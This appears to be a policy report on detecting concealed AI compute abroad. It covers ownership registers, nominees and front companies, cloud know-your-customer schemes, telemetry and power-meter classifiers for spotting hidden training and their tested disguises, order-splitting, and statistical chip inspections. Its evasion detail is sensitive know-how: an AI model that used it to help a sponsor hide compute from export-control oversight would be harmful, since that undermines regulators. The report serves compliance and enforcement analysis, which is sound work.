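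The old standard therefore applied when BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, and BIS had to name each related company. The seven names did not include an Australian subsidiary that appears in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts. The Affiliates Rule would have covered that subsidiary automatically if Megaspeed still owned at least half of it. The rule's suspension matters less for subsidiaries of Chinese companies, at least for advanced chips, because the headquarters rule already applies to those subsidiaries.

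### One chain, several answers

Suppose Alder is on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule is in force. Alder's founder, Ash, owns 80% of Alder. Alder owns 50% of Cedar, and a businessman in state C owns the rest. Cedar owns 50% of Birch. A pension fund in state B owns the other half and has the right to appoint most of Birch's directors.

Multiplying the stakes gives Alder 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of Birch, and Ash 0.8 × 25% = 20%.

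| Test applied to Birch | Result |
|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | State B |
| Headquarters | State B, if its managers work there |
| Ultimate parent | Probably the pension fund, in state B |
| Affiliates Rule | Restricted in the same way as Alder |
| Register of people with 20% or more | Ash, if the register multiplies stakes |
| Register of people with more than 25% | Not Ash |
| Control by other means | The pension fund |

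Some registers follow the chain only through majority holdings instead of multiplying stakes. Such a register would not trace Birch to Ash at any threshold, because Alder owns exactly half of Cedar.

If Alder then sells 1% of Cedar to the businessman, its interest in Birch falls only from 25% to 24.5%, but neither Cedar nor Birch is restricted any longer. If the businessman also lets Alder choose Cedar's directors, Alder gains control of Cedar even though it owns less of the company than before. A supplier that learned of the agreement would have a red flag to investigate, but the 50% test would not apply.

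### The registers

Public company registers typically list directors and, in some countries, direct shareholders. Beneficial-ownership registers are supposed to name the people behind those shareholders. The international standard is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering rules and evaluates countries' compliance. *Requirements of BNM and SSM on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons*, a note by Malaysia's central bank (BNM) and companies registrar (SSM), states that the authorities must have timely access to adequate and accurate ownership information.

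| Place | Who counts as an owner | Who may look | Penalties for not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | More than 25% of shares or votes, or significant control | Public authorities | Fines up to S$25,000 |
| Malaysia | At least 20% of shares or votes, or effective control | Authorities, institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, and people with the owners' consent | Fines up to 20,000 ringgit, plus daily fines |
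| British Virgin Islands | At least 10%, or control | Authorities; access for people with a "legitimate interest" planned from 2026 | Fines and removal from the company register |
| United States, since March 2025 | At least 25%, or substantial control, but only for companies formed abroad and registered to do business there | Authorities, and banks with the customer's consent | Daily fines; up to two years in prison for willful violations |
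| European Union | Generally more than 25%, or control; 25% or more from July 2027 | Authorities, institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, and people with a legitimate interest | Set by each member state |
| FATF Recommendation 24 | Threshold no higher than 25%, or control | Authorities; public access optional | "Proportionate and dissuasive" |

None of these places gives the general public full access. In Malaysia, SSM's *Beneficial Ownership Information* requires most outside applicants to get written consent from all of a company's beneficial owners. A journalist who suspected that Alder secretly owned a Malaysian company would need consent from the owners they were trying to identify. An international verifier would probably have to ask the host government to search on its behalf.

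Anyone could once look up who owned a company in the EU, but the EU's highest court struck down general public access on November 22, 2022, ruling that it seriously interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection. The EU has since passed a law that presumes journalists and civil society groups working on financial crime have a legitimate interest in ownership information. A reporter investigating chip diversion could probably qualify for access, but a researcher who only wants to list the owners of every large data center might not.

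The United States, by contrast, reduced disclosure the most. In March 2025, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Foreign companies also no longer have to report their American owners. If Alder held its Birch shares through a new Delaware company, that company would not have to tell FinCEN about Alder or Ash.

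The fines are small for this industry. Singapore's maximum is about US$19,000 and Malaysia's is about US$5,000 before daily fines, both less than Indosat paid for a single Blackwell chip. Anyone who knowingly files a false statement can go to prison in both countries, but prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew who the real owner was.

Registers that list people also work badly for large, widely held sponsors. If nobody owns 25% of a listed technology company, its subsidiary may record only a senior manager. The subsidiary's ordinary shareholder list could be more useful, since it might name the parent company. The public database of legal entity identifiers, codes that many companies need for financial trading, is also useful. It records each company's direct and ultimate parents under accounting rules, although companies report these themselves and can decline to name a parent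 for certain reasons.

### How accurate are the entries?

By October 31, 2025, between about 94% and 99.8% of Malaysian companies had submitted ownership information, depending on the state (SSM, 2025). But these rates don't measure whether the information is accurate, and a company set up to hide its owner has more reason than others to file a false name or not file at all.

FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rated the country "largely compliant" with Recommendation 24 but only moderately effective at making companies' ownership transparent. Malaysia collected ownership information in several ways, it found, but did not yet fully meet law enforcement's needs. FATF's *Legal Persons and Arrangements* (2015) had found gaps in the accuracy and timeliness of the Malaysian registry but expected them to matter less over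 time. Malaysia's result is better than most. In 2022 FATF reported that about half of the countries it had evaluated had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9% applied them effectively.

The British register is free and public, but nobody checked what companies filed. Global Witness, a campaign group, analyzed it in 2018 and found more than 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under the age of two. Outsiders found these errors because they could download the data. Britain has since begun to require owners and directors to verify their identities, which should remove most of these errors but won't remove nominees.

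A nominee is a person who holds shares or a directorship for someone else. Many countries allow nominees if the company declares them. Since 2025, companies in Singapore have had to tell the registrar which directors and shareholders are nominees and whom they represent. The public can see that someone is a nominee, but only the authorities can see for whom. An undeclared nominee can still pass an identity check because their passport is real, even though their claim to own the shares is false.

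For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a customer could get an anonymous company. They posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in over 180 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. The emails are more than a decade old and many countries have tightened their laws since, so these shares could be much lower today. The ranking is still a reason not to assume that a company in the British Virgin Islands is harder to trace than one in Delaware.

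No study measures how often nominees keep a company's real owner off an ownership register. FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence agencies, examined 106 cases of hidden ownership in 2018, but investigators had already uncovered all of them, so the sample excludes nominees who were never caught. A verifier could get a better estimate by choosing some data center companies at random and tracing where each shareholder's money came from.

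### Control without shares

Suppose Hazel, an entrepreneur who lives in state B, owns all of Birch and has invested $10 million in it. Alder pays $990 million in advance for five years of Birch's entire capacity, and Birch spends the money on servers. In return, Birch gives Alder a charge over all its assets, a legal claim that lets Alder seize or sell them if Birch breaks the contract. Birch also promises not to borrow elsewhere, accept other customers or replace its director without Alder's consent.

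Alder owns no shares, so Birch passes every test based on incorporation, headquarters or ownership percentages, and a truthful entry in the ownership register names Hazel. But Alder provided 99% of the money and would bear almost all the loss if the servers became worthless. If Birch defaults, Alder can probably appoint someone to run the company.

None of this makes Hazel a front, since she may have found the site, negotiated for power and persuaded a large customer to finance her business. Banks that lend to data centers demand similar promises. It would be more suspicious if she received a fixed fee instead of the profits, if Alder's staff ran the servers, or if Alder had an option to buy her shares for one dollar.

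A test that counts control by means other than ownership could in principle cover Alder, but officials are reluctant to apply it to ordinary business contracts. Under British guidance, lenders, suppliers and customers do not normally count as controllers merely because of their contracts. Without this exception, banks might have to register as owners of their large borrowers.

Accounting rules are more flexible because they can treat Birch as Alder's subsidiary even if Alder owns no shares in it. The international standard on consolidated accounts requires this if Alder can direct the activities that most affect Birch's results, gains or loses from those results, and can use its power to affect them. However, the consolidation would appear in Alder's accounts, where Birch might be one of hundreds of small entries, and state A might not require Alder to publish accounts at all.

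### Which filings would show the arrangement?

The charge is the best clue. In Singapore and Malaysia, a company must register most charges within 30 days, and anyone can search the register for a fee. If the company goes bankrupt, an unregistered charge generally can't be enforced against other creditors. In the United States, lenders file similar public notices with state governments. In the British Virgin Islands, public registration is voluntary, but a creditor who registers gets priority over later ones.

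An investigator could search these registers for data center companies whose main secured creditor is a technology company instead of a bank. This search might have found Apex's claim on Speedmatrix long before the news reports. It would also produce false alarms, since equipment makers often sell on credit and take security over the goods. And it could miss a careful sponsor. Alder could have a bank hold the security on its behalf, so that only the bank's name appears, or it could own the servers itself and lease them to Birch, so that it needs no charge over Birch's assets.

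Birch's accounts would show the $990 million as a liability, because Birch has been paid for services it has yet to provide. The notes should also describe the assets pledged as security, but they might not name the customer. Companies with publicly traded shares or debt must disclose when one customer brings in at least 10% of revenue, though international rules let them withhold the customer's identity. Private companies don't have to disclose this.

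Related-party notes, which cover dealings with owners, managers and companies in the same group, are even less likely to help. Under the international standard, a customer is not a related party simply because the business depends on it. An auditor who accepts Hazel as the real owner could approve accounts with no related-party note about Alder.

Birch may not have to publish accounts either, because Singapore exempts solvent private companies that have no more than 20 shareholders, none of them companies. Birch's finances would therefore be more private if Hazel owned it personally than if a known foreign company did. Even if a Singapore company with a calendar financial year had to file, its accounts covering a January 2026 prepayment would normally be due by the end of July 2027, about 18 months after the payment, whereas the charge would be public within weeks.

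Prospectuses and similar filings, such as those that revealed Nscale's dependence on Spring, contain the most detail, including important contracts and the risks of losing them. But a company publishes them only when it wants money from the public, which it doesn't need if a sponsor pays for everything in advance.

### The case against wider disclosure

The European court was concerned about privacy. A public register can reveal a person's wealth and investments to anyone, including criminals, and nobody can withdraw the information once others have copied it. Owners in countries with frequent kidnappings or political persecution have particular reason to worry.

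Cost is another objection. Before it exempted American companies, FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to file in the first year. It estimated that a first report would cost about $85 for a company with a simple structure and about $2,600 for one with a complicated structure. Critics said that small businesses would pay most of the cost and that criminals would file false reports.

Many holding companies also serve legitimate purposes. They let investors from several countries share a project under one familiar body of law, and they keep a failed data center from bankrupting its parent company. Publishing every shareholder's name could reveal a confidential investment or let competitors learn where a company plans to build.

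These objections are much weaker against a disclosure duty that applies only to large AI clusters. If each of the 775 foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues found had five companies in its ownership chain and every report cost $2,600, the total would be about $10 million, or 0.4% of the $2.5 billion in hardware that ByteDance reportedly planned to use at one site. The companies could report confidentially to a regulator or verifier, which would protect investors' home addresses and business plans. They could also report who prepaid for capacity, who holds a security interest in the chips and who can replace the directors, information that ordinary ownership registers largely omit.

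Confidential filing leaves all the checking to officials, who may lack time or have political reasons not to look. Journalists found most of the known foreign clusters, partly by searching public records. A reasonable compromise would keep charges and the names of parent companies public but restrict access to personal details, since few of the privacy objections apply to a company's name.

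## What would checks on cloud customers reveal?

Checks on cloud customers would reveal most about sponsors that rent large clusters in their own name or through a subsidiary. The provider usually already knows who these customers are. For example, Indosat knew that INF Tech would use its racks, and Nscale had a contract with a ByteDance subsidiary. A legal duty to check would mainly turn this knowledge into records that a government could request. Checks would reveal less about a sponsor behind a front company, and very little about one that owns its chips and only leases space for them. Providers can measure how much computing a customer does without reading its data, and in tests, researchers can distinguish training from other work with over 95% accuracy. But in the main tests, researchers have not tried to distinguish language models from recommender systems, which the US rule exempts.

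### How a scheme would work

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting the checks that banks carry out on their customers. Their scheme would apply only to customers using enough computing to train a leading model. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used for GPT-4 and revising the threshold as training methods improve. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could apply it without looking at a customer's work. With the assumptions used earlier for the B200, GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations correspond to:

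2 × 10^25 ÷ (2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

Suppose Alder, the AI developer in the earlier example, asks Birch for 4,000 B200s for six months. The order comes to about 17.5 million chip-hours, so Birch would have to check Alder before giving it access. If Alder instead began with a small order and kept extending it, Birch's billing system would alert staff at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and Birch would cut Alder off at 100% unless Alder had passed the check.

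Alder would have to provide proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the names, nationalities and identity numbers of its beneficial owners. Birch would compare these with government registers. It would also ask what the chips are for and whether Alder plans to sublet them. Warning signs would include money from an unclear source, a request for far more computing than leading models need, logins from a country of concern, and large data transfers to or from that country. Birch would report high-risk customers to the government, which could order Birch to suspend service. Birch would keep records of both accepted and refused customers, so investigators could later find out whether Alder had been refused elsewhere.

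Some of these signs are easy to remove. A virtual private network disguises where a customer logs in, and the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia avoided a large data transfer over the internet. Payment is harder to disguise, because tens of millions of dollars have to come from some bank account. If the payer is not the named customer, Birch has good reason to ask more questions.

### From a cloud rule to chip rules

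In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a proposal to make American cloud providers and their foreign resellers identify their customers. They would also have had to report dealings with foreign parties that could help train large AI models for malicious cyber activity. Violators would have faced civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's because its identity checks covered foreign customers of every size.

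The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized its proposed know-your-customer rule for AI cloud providers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. President Trump had revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting requirement that January.

The government has instead added customer checks to its rules on chip sales. In May 2025 BIS gave exporters a list of warning signs that a buyer might divert chips. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* mentions buyers that give no final installation address and data centers that cannot confirm they have the infrastructure to run the chips. These signs might expose a front company that plans to ship chips onward, but they would not have exposed the rental deals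 with Indosat or Nscale, which had real data centers.

The January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China come closer to a check on cloud customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the seller's application must describe how the buyer will screen its remote users and list any located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A cloud company can gain new customers every week, so this list may soon be out of date. BIS plans to check that what applicants certify is accurate, but the buyer in China is responsible for the daily screening.

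The November 2026 rule goes further, since BIS expects overseas data centers themselves to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. So a provider in Malaysia now has a stricter duty to investigate a Chinese customer than a provider in Virginia does. American providers must still avoid customers under US sanctions.

Nvidia does much of the checking when it approves its cloud partners. It has a lot of leverage, because a cloud company will also want spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. But Nvidia profits from approving a buyer, and the approval comes before many of the buyer's tenants have signed up. Nvidia approved Megaspeed, for example, and later stopped selling to it. Sellers could repeat the check with every large order and require the buyer to name its biggest tenants each time.

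### What a provider can see

How much a provider knows depends on what it rents out. "Bare" machines are a third option between an ordinary cloud service and colocation. The provider owns them, but the customer controls all the software. The table is partly based on Heim and colleagues' survey of providers' data.

| Information | Cloud service | Bare machines | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's stated name and source of payment | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the company leasing the space |
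| Number and type of chips | Yes | Yes | Only an upper limit, from the power contract |
| Length of use | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from electricity use |
| Traffic between servers | Yes | If the provider runs the network | Usually not |
| Power draw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Readings from inside the chips | Often | Only if the customer cooperates | Only if the customer cooperates |
| Code, data and finished model | Not without permission | Not without permission | Not without permission |

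Even customers who give a false name can hardly falsify how many chips they reserve or how long they use them. As in the earlier calculations, these figures give only an upper limit on the computing used for any one project. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run.

Traffic between servers shows which machines are working together. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in regular patterns while sending little to the outside world. Steady, heavy traffic to another data center could mean the two sites are sharing a job.

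A colocation landlord knows much less, but it does know how much power each tenant has contracted for. At the power draw of the Blackwell racks described earlier, the 334 B200s needed to exceed the November limit would require about 560 kilowatts before cooling. Landlords could therefore check every tenant that leases more than half a megawatt, without knowing what is in the racks. Many of these tenants would have ordinary servers, but few would be hard to clear.

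### Telling training from other work

Early research on identifying jobs used data from computing centers. Heim and colleagues cite a study that identified AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that distinguishes training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The program was 98.2% accurate, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging about 3.1% of other work. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were hidden training runs, a program with these error rates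 would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30 other jobs, so a provider would have to treat each flag as a reason to ask questions.

The researchers also tested 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference. The program caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, even when the disguise was new to it. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, on single-chip disguises that the researchers designed by studying an earlier version of the program. The multi-chip result matters more here because large models need many chips, although none of the tests used more than eight at once.

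The provider also has to be able to trust the readings. A cloud provider that controls the host software can prevent its customer from changing them, but a customer renting bare machines could send readings from a harmless job instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 and measuring the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The main sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. But they tested only one chip, and installing such probes in a data center would require physical access.

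A meter on the building's electricity supply would be more practical. During training, all the chips compute for a while and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

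The best disguise tested varied the amount of work between exchanges. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but only 13% of training runs disguised this way escaped detection for a full day. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more computing. A sponsor might accept the extra computing if secrecy were important enough.

These results come from a simulated data center that has not been tested against a real one, and its main job had 90% of the computing power. If Alder used a tenth of a building with many other tenants, its rhythm would be much harder to pick out, so Birch would need separate meters for its large customers. Batteries could also hide the rhythm by supplying power when the chips compute and recharging when they pause. Operators may install batteries that do this anyway, to protect the electricity grid. Kimpson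 and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Could a provider recognize a recommender?

None of these three studies included recommender systems. Rahman and Tajdari trained mainly image and language models, and all of Gargiulo and Kulp's AI models were language models. The power meter detects a rhythm, and training a recommender on many chips could easily produce a similar one. A customer claiming the recommender exemption would be admitting to training something, so the provider would have to find out what the customer was training.

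Heavy memory use, all-to-all traffic and a low rate of arithmetic would support a customer's claim to be training a recommender. *Impact of RoCE Congestion Control Policies on Distributed Training of DNNs* (2022) describes how a typical recommender splits its huge lookup tables across many chips. Each chip must then exchange data with all the others to look up entries, as well as to combine what the chips have learned. *Building a Performance Model for Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training on GPUs* (2022) adds that this type of recommender may leave much of a chip's computing power unused.

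But many language models now produce all-to-all traffic too. In "mixture-of-experts" models, such as DeepSeek's V3, each piece of text goes to only a few specialized parts of the model, which may be on different chips. And recommenders increasingly resemble language models. A classifier trained on both kinds of model might still distinguish them, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. Someone should test this, because a provider can't otherwise know how far to trust the classifier.

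The size of a cluster is not a good clue either. According to *MTrainS* (2023), recommender systems used more than half of Meta's AI training resources, so ByteDance could plausibly need tens of thousands of chips to recommend videos. A provider could check whether the cluster regularly receives new data from the app, because recommender systems need frequent updates on what users watch or buy. This would catch a careless customer, but others could get around the check by sending the data without using it.

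Another option is confidential computing, in which a chip or server runs a job in a protected area and produces a signed record of the software it is running. A customer could use this to prove it was running an approved recommender without showing the provider its data. Heim and colleagues caution that such methods are not yet proven in commercial use.

### Resellers and divided orders

If Birch sells capacity to a reseller, Birch's records name only the reseller. The 2024 proposal dealt with this by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Birch's contracts could likewise require resellers to check their customers and to impose the same duty on any resellers below them. Resellers will be reluctant to give Birch their customer lists, since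 Birch could use them to win over those customers, but they could give the names to an independent auditor instead.

Birch can also check a reseller's claims against Birch's own network data. A reseller that says it serves 50 small companies should not have 4,000 chips working on one job.

A sponsor can also divide its work among providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that all of a provider's customers may be working for a single actor. Alder could use seven shell companies, each renting just under the November limit from a different provider. Each account would also stay below Egan and Heim's threshold for more than two years, so no provider would have to look closely at Alder.

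Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this. Competitors may worry that exchanging customer lists would break antitrust law, but US authorities have said that companies can properly share information about cyber threats. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. The method would find no matches if Alder's shell companies all had different names, so the providers would have to compare beneficial owners and bank accounts as well.

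Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that providers can detect divided work efficiently. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on whether each provider can identify the jobs on its own chips. Work that runs at several sites at once should be easier to find, because the sites must exchange results. If Alder instead trains a model at one provider for a month and then moves it to the next, the sites need no connection, and only the providers' combined records would show the total.

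### Providers that would rather not ask

A provider loses revenue when it refuses a customer. Heim and colleagues see the strongest incentive to collude where the provider and the AI developer have close financial ties. Apex's prepayments to Megaspeed are an example of such ties, though they don't prove collusion. A provider that owes its largest customer billions of dollars would find it hard to cut that customer off.

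Banks had the same incentive. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for about the first decade of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also began splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, and Congress responded by making this a crime.

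Enforcement did not permanently solve the problem. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years.

Overall, banks' checks produce poor results for their cost. Financial institutions spent an estimated $274 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, according to a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze only about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol found in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. In a 2018 survey of American banks by their lobby group, police or other agencies followed up on a median of only 4% of suspicious activity reports. These figures leave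 out crimes the checks deterred, which nobody can count directly.

Checks on large computing customers could work better than banks' checks on their customers. A bank has millions of customers, while a cloud provider has few that rent thousands of chips, so it can investigate each of them. A money launderer can also split a million dollars into small deposits and easily recombine them later, whereas splitting a large training run makes it slower and harder to manage.

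Egan and Heim propose penalties, spot checks, and rewards for employees who report violations. Outside auditors could compare a provider's customer files with its electricity use and network records. Regulators could also send fake customers with suspicious stories, as *Global Shell Games* did with firms that set up companies. Unlike audits of paperwork, this would directly measure how many providers ask the right questions.

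### Providers outside the scheme

A national law binds foreign providers only if the government has some power over them. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW of power capacity. Most belonged to leading US technology companies, but customers who wanted to avoid checks could use the others. Egan and Heim recommended an international body to set common standards, like the one that sets rules for banks.

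The United States has since relied more on its ability to cut off chip supplies. BIS is also threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. This pressure works best on companies like Aolani that plan to keep expanding. It is much weaker against a company set up to serve one customer for five years and then close, because that company may never need another shipment.

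Conditions on sales also do not cover providers that use smuggled or Chinese-made chips. A sponsor that owns chips through a subsidiary and runs them itself has no outside provider to carry out a customer check. Egan and Heim suggest that a later version of the scheme could require companies to keep the same records on their own large clusters.

### Privacy and competition

Customers pay cloud companies partly for secrecy, and an AI developer's code and data may be worth billions of dollars. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme uses billing records and does not require providers to read anything confidential. This is a good answer for identity checks and chip-hours, but it is less convincing for detailed monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover parts of a model or even users' text. A building meter that takes two readings a second reveals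 much less than a probe that takes ten million a second, so regulators should prefer the slower instrument where it is good enough.

Foreign customers also have to worry about who receives the reports. Heim and colleagues note that US authorities ordered Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022 under a surveillance law, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with Washington. That might work between allies, but not if the customer's government is sponsoring the concealed computing.

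Some of the proposed warning signs could be unfair. Egan and Heim's list includes directors with links to research institutions in a country of concern, a sign that would also flag many honest scientists. A provider afraid of penalties might refuse anyone with a Chinese background. Regulators could reduce this risk by giving more weight to who owns, controls and pays for a company than to where its staff studied or worked.

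The main commercial objection is that checks drive customers to competitors with fewer rules. Critics of the 2024 proposal also doubted that identifying every foreign customer would do much to stop cyberattacks. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, an industry group, asked that providers be allowed to rely on their customers' own statements about AI models. This would keep costs down, but a customer could evade the check by signing a false statement.

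A high threshold answers much of the cost objection, because small customers would be unaffected and only a few providers rent out clusters that large. But even with a high threshold, customer checks would tell Microsoft and Google, which develop AI models while renting chips to other developers, who is planning a large training run and when. Providers could keep this information from their own AI teams, as banks separate their traders from staff who know about clients' deals, and an auditor could check that they do.

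## Can chips abroad be counted without trusting the operator?

Inspectors can count chips abroad without relying on the operator's word if they get the serial numbers from the manufacturer and choose which racks to see. By checking about 60 racks at random, they can detect that one in twenty is missing, even in a very large data center. They can also verify roughly where newer chips are by timing the chips' responses to signals from servers at known locations. Customs statistics are much less useful for counting chips because their errors can be larger than the clusters inspectors are looking for.

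### Balancing the account

Chip accounting compares the number of chips that should be in a country with the number inspectors can find there. The expected number is the chips imported minus those re-exported or retired. If inspectors find fewer, someone may have diverted the missing chips. Nuclear inspectors keep the same kind of account for uranium and plutonium, but they have to measure powders and liquids. Chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so an exact count is possible in principle.

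The import figure is often an estimate because customs codes for computers are broad. A server with eight B200s can enter a country under the same code as an ordinary web server, and the customs record may give only the number of boxes, their weight and their value. An official then has to guess how much of that value came from AI servers and divide that amount by a typical price per chip.

Suppose state B had no accelerators three years ago and has since imported $5 billion of goods under the server code. A sample of invoices suggests that AI servers made up 80% to 90% of the value and cost $40,000 to $45,000 per chip. The middle of both ranges gives:

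$5 billion × 0.85 ÷ $42,500 = 100,000 chips

The true number could be as low as 89,000 or as high as 112,500.

| Entry in state B's account | Best estimate | Range due to the customs error |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 100,000 | 89,000 to 112,500 |
| Re-exports | −12,000 | |
| Retired chips | −3,000 | |
| **Chips that should be there** | **85,000** | **74,000 to 97,500** |
| Chips on data center operators' lists | 72,000 | |
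| Chips on two lists after a resale | −4,000 | |
| Chips in warehouses | +10,000 | |
| **Chips found** | **78,000** | |
| **Gap** | **7,000** | **4,000 too many to 19,500 missing** |

An official who only compared the operators' lists with the expected stock would see a gap of 13,000 chips. Some firms sold servers to other firms in state B but left them on their own lists, so 4,000 chips are counted twice, and correcting for this raises the gap to 17,000. Distributors and half-finished data centers hold another 10,000 chips in boxes, which reduces the gap to 7,000. Storage could also be an innocent explanation for the reported gap in Megaspeed's chips.

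If the 7,000 missing chips were B200s, they could match the computation of GPT-4's training in about six weeks, under the same assumptions as before. But a gap of 7,000 is well within the error in the customs estimate of imports. Inspectors could rule out an overestimate only if the gap exceeded about 11,000 chips, or 13% of the expected stock. That threshold would be higher if the figures for re-exports and retired chips were also uncertain.

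Better import records would help more than further searching. If the server makers listed the serial number of every chip they shipped to state B, the import error would almost disappear, and a gap of 7,000 chips would need an explanation. The records would need to show where the chips went rather than who paid for them. According to Fortune, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025, but shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1% to 2%. Counting by billing address would therefore have overstated Singapore's share by a factor of roughly ten or more.

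### What an end-use check can confirm

BIS checks some buyers before granting a licence, to see whether they are genuine, and some shipments after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. In the early 2020s it made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of these end-use checks a year in some 50 to 60 countries, across all types of controlled goods, from aircraft parts to chips. It had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, in cities such as Singapore, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, New Delhi, Hong Kong and Beijing, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS also uses embassy staff and agents who travel from the United States, and it may have added officers since.

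End-use inspections have historically covered less than 1% of goods, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. That rate is less discouraging for AI chips than for most goods, because a few hundred sites hold a large share of the chips. Richardson and colleagues found 775 foreign data center projects, and 1,500 checks a year would let BIS visit each one almost twice if it inspected nothing else. The shortage of officers matters most in Southeast Asia, because of the risk of diversion there.

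BIS officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's cooperation. For example, Singapore's police went with them to Megaspeed. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can restrict a company if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and can move the company to the Entity List after another 60 days.

During a visit, officers can confirm that the buyer occupies the address, that the building has enough power and cooling for the chips, and that the right machines are in the racks, but not that the machines will still be there a week later. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions smuggling schemes in which companies took the accelerators out of servers after an inspection. It also recounts an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward.

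Nvidia also visits customers after delivery to check that its products are still where they are permitted to be. It has better records than BIS of what each customer bought but less power over a customer that refuses entry.

### Serial numbers and random samples

If Birch, the cloud company in the earlier example, gave inspectors a list of its racks, it could leave out the ones it had sold to Alder. The inspectors should therefore get the list from the server maker. The maker has to record which chips went into which server, because individual accelerators are much harder to trace once they are installed.

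Inspectors then go to the racks they have chosen, read the labels and open some of the servers. But a dishonest operator could copy a label or program a server to display false serial numbers. A better test uses a secret key that the manufacturer stores in the chip. The inspectors send the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only this key can produce. This process, called attestation, proves the chip's identity as long as nobody has extracted the key.

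An operator with two data centers might also show inspectors the same racks twice. Visiting both sites on the same day prevents this, as do tamper-evident seals. Surprise visits also help, because a rack of 72 Blackwell chips weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling. An operator could hardly move dozens of them overnight, but could with a month's warning.

Inspectors don't need to check every rack. Suppose Birch bought 500 racks with 72 chips each, the size of the cluster that ByteDance reportedly planned, and has secretly sold 25 of them. Each rack that the inspectors pick at random from the maker's list has a 95% chance of being present. The chance that *n* picks all turn out to be present is about 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing rack, the inspectors need 0.95ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

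n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 racks

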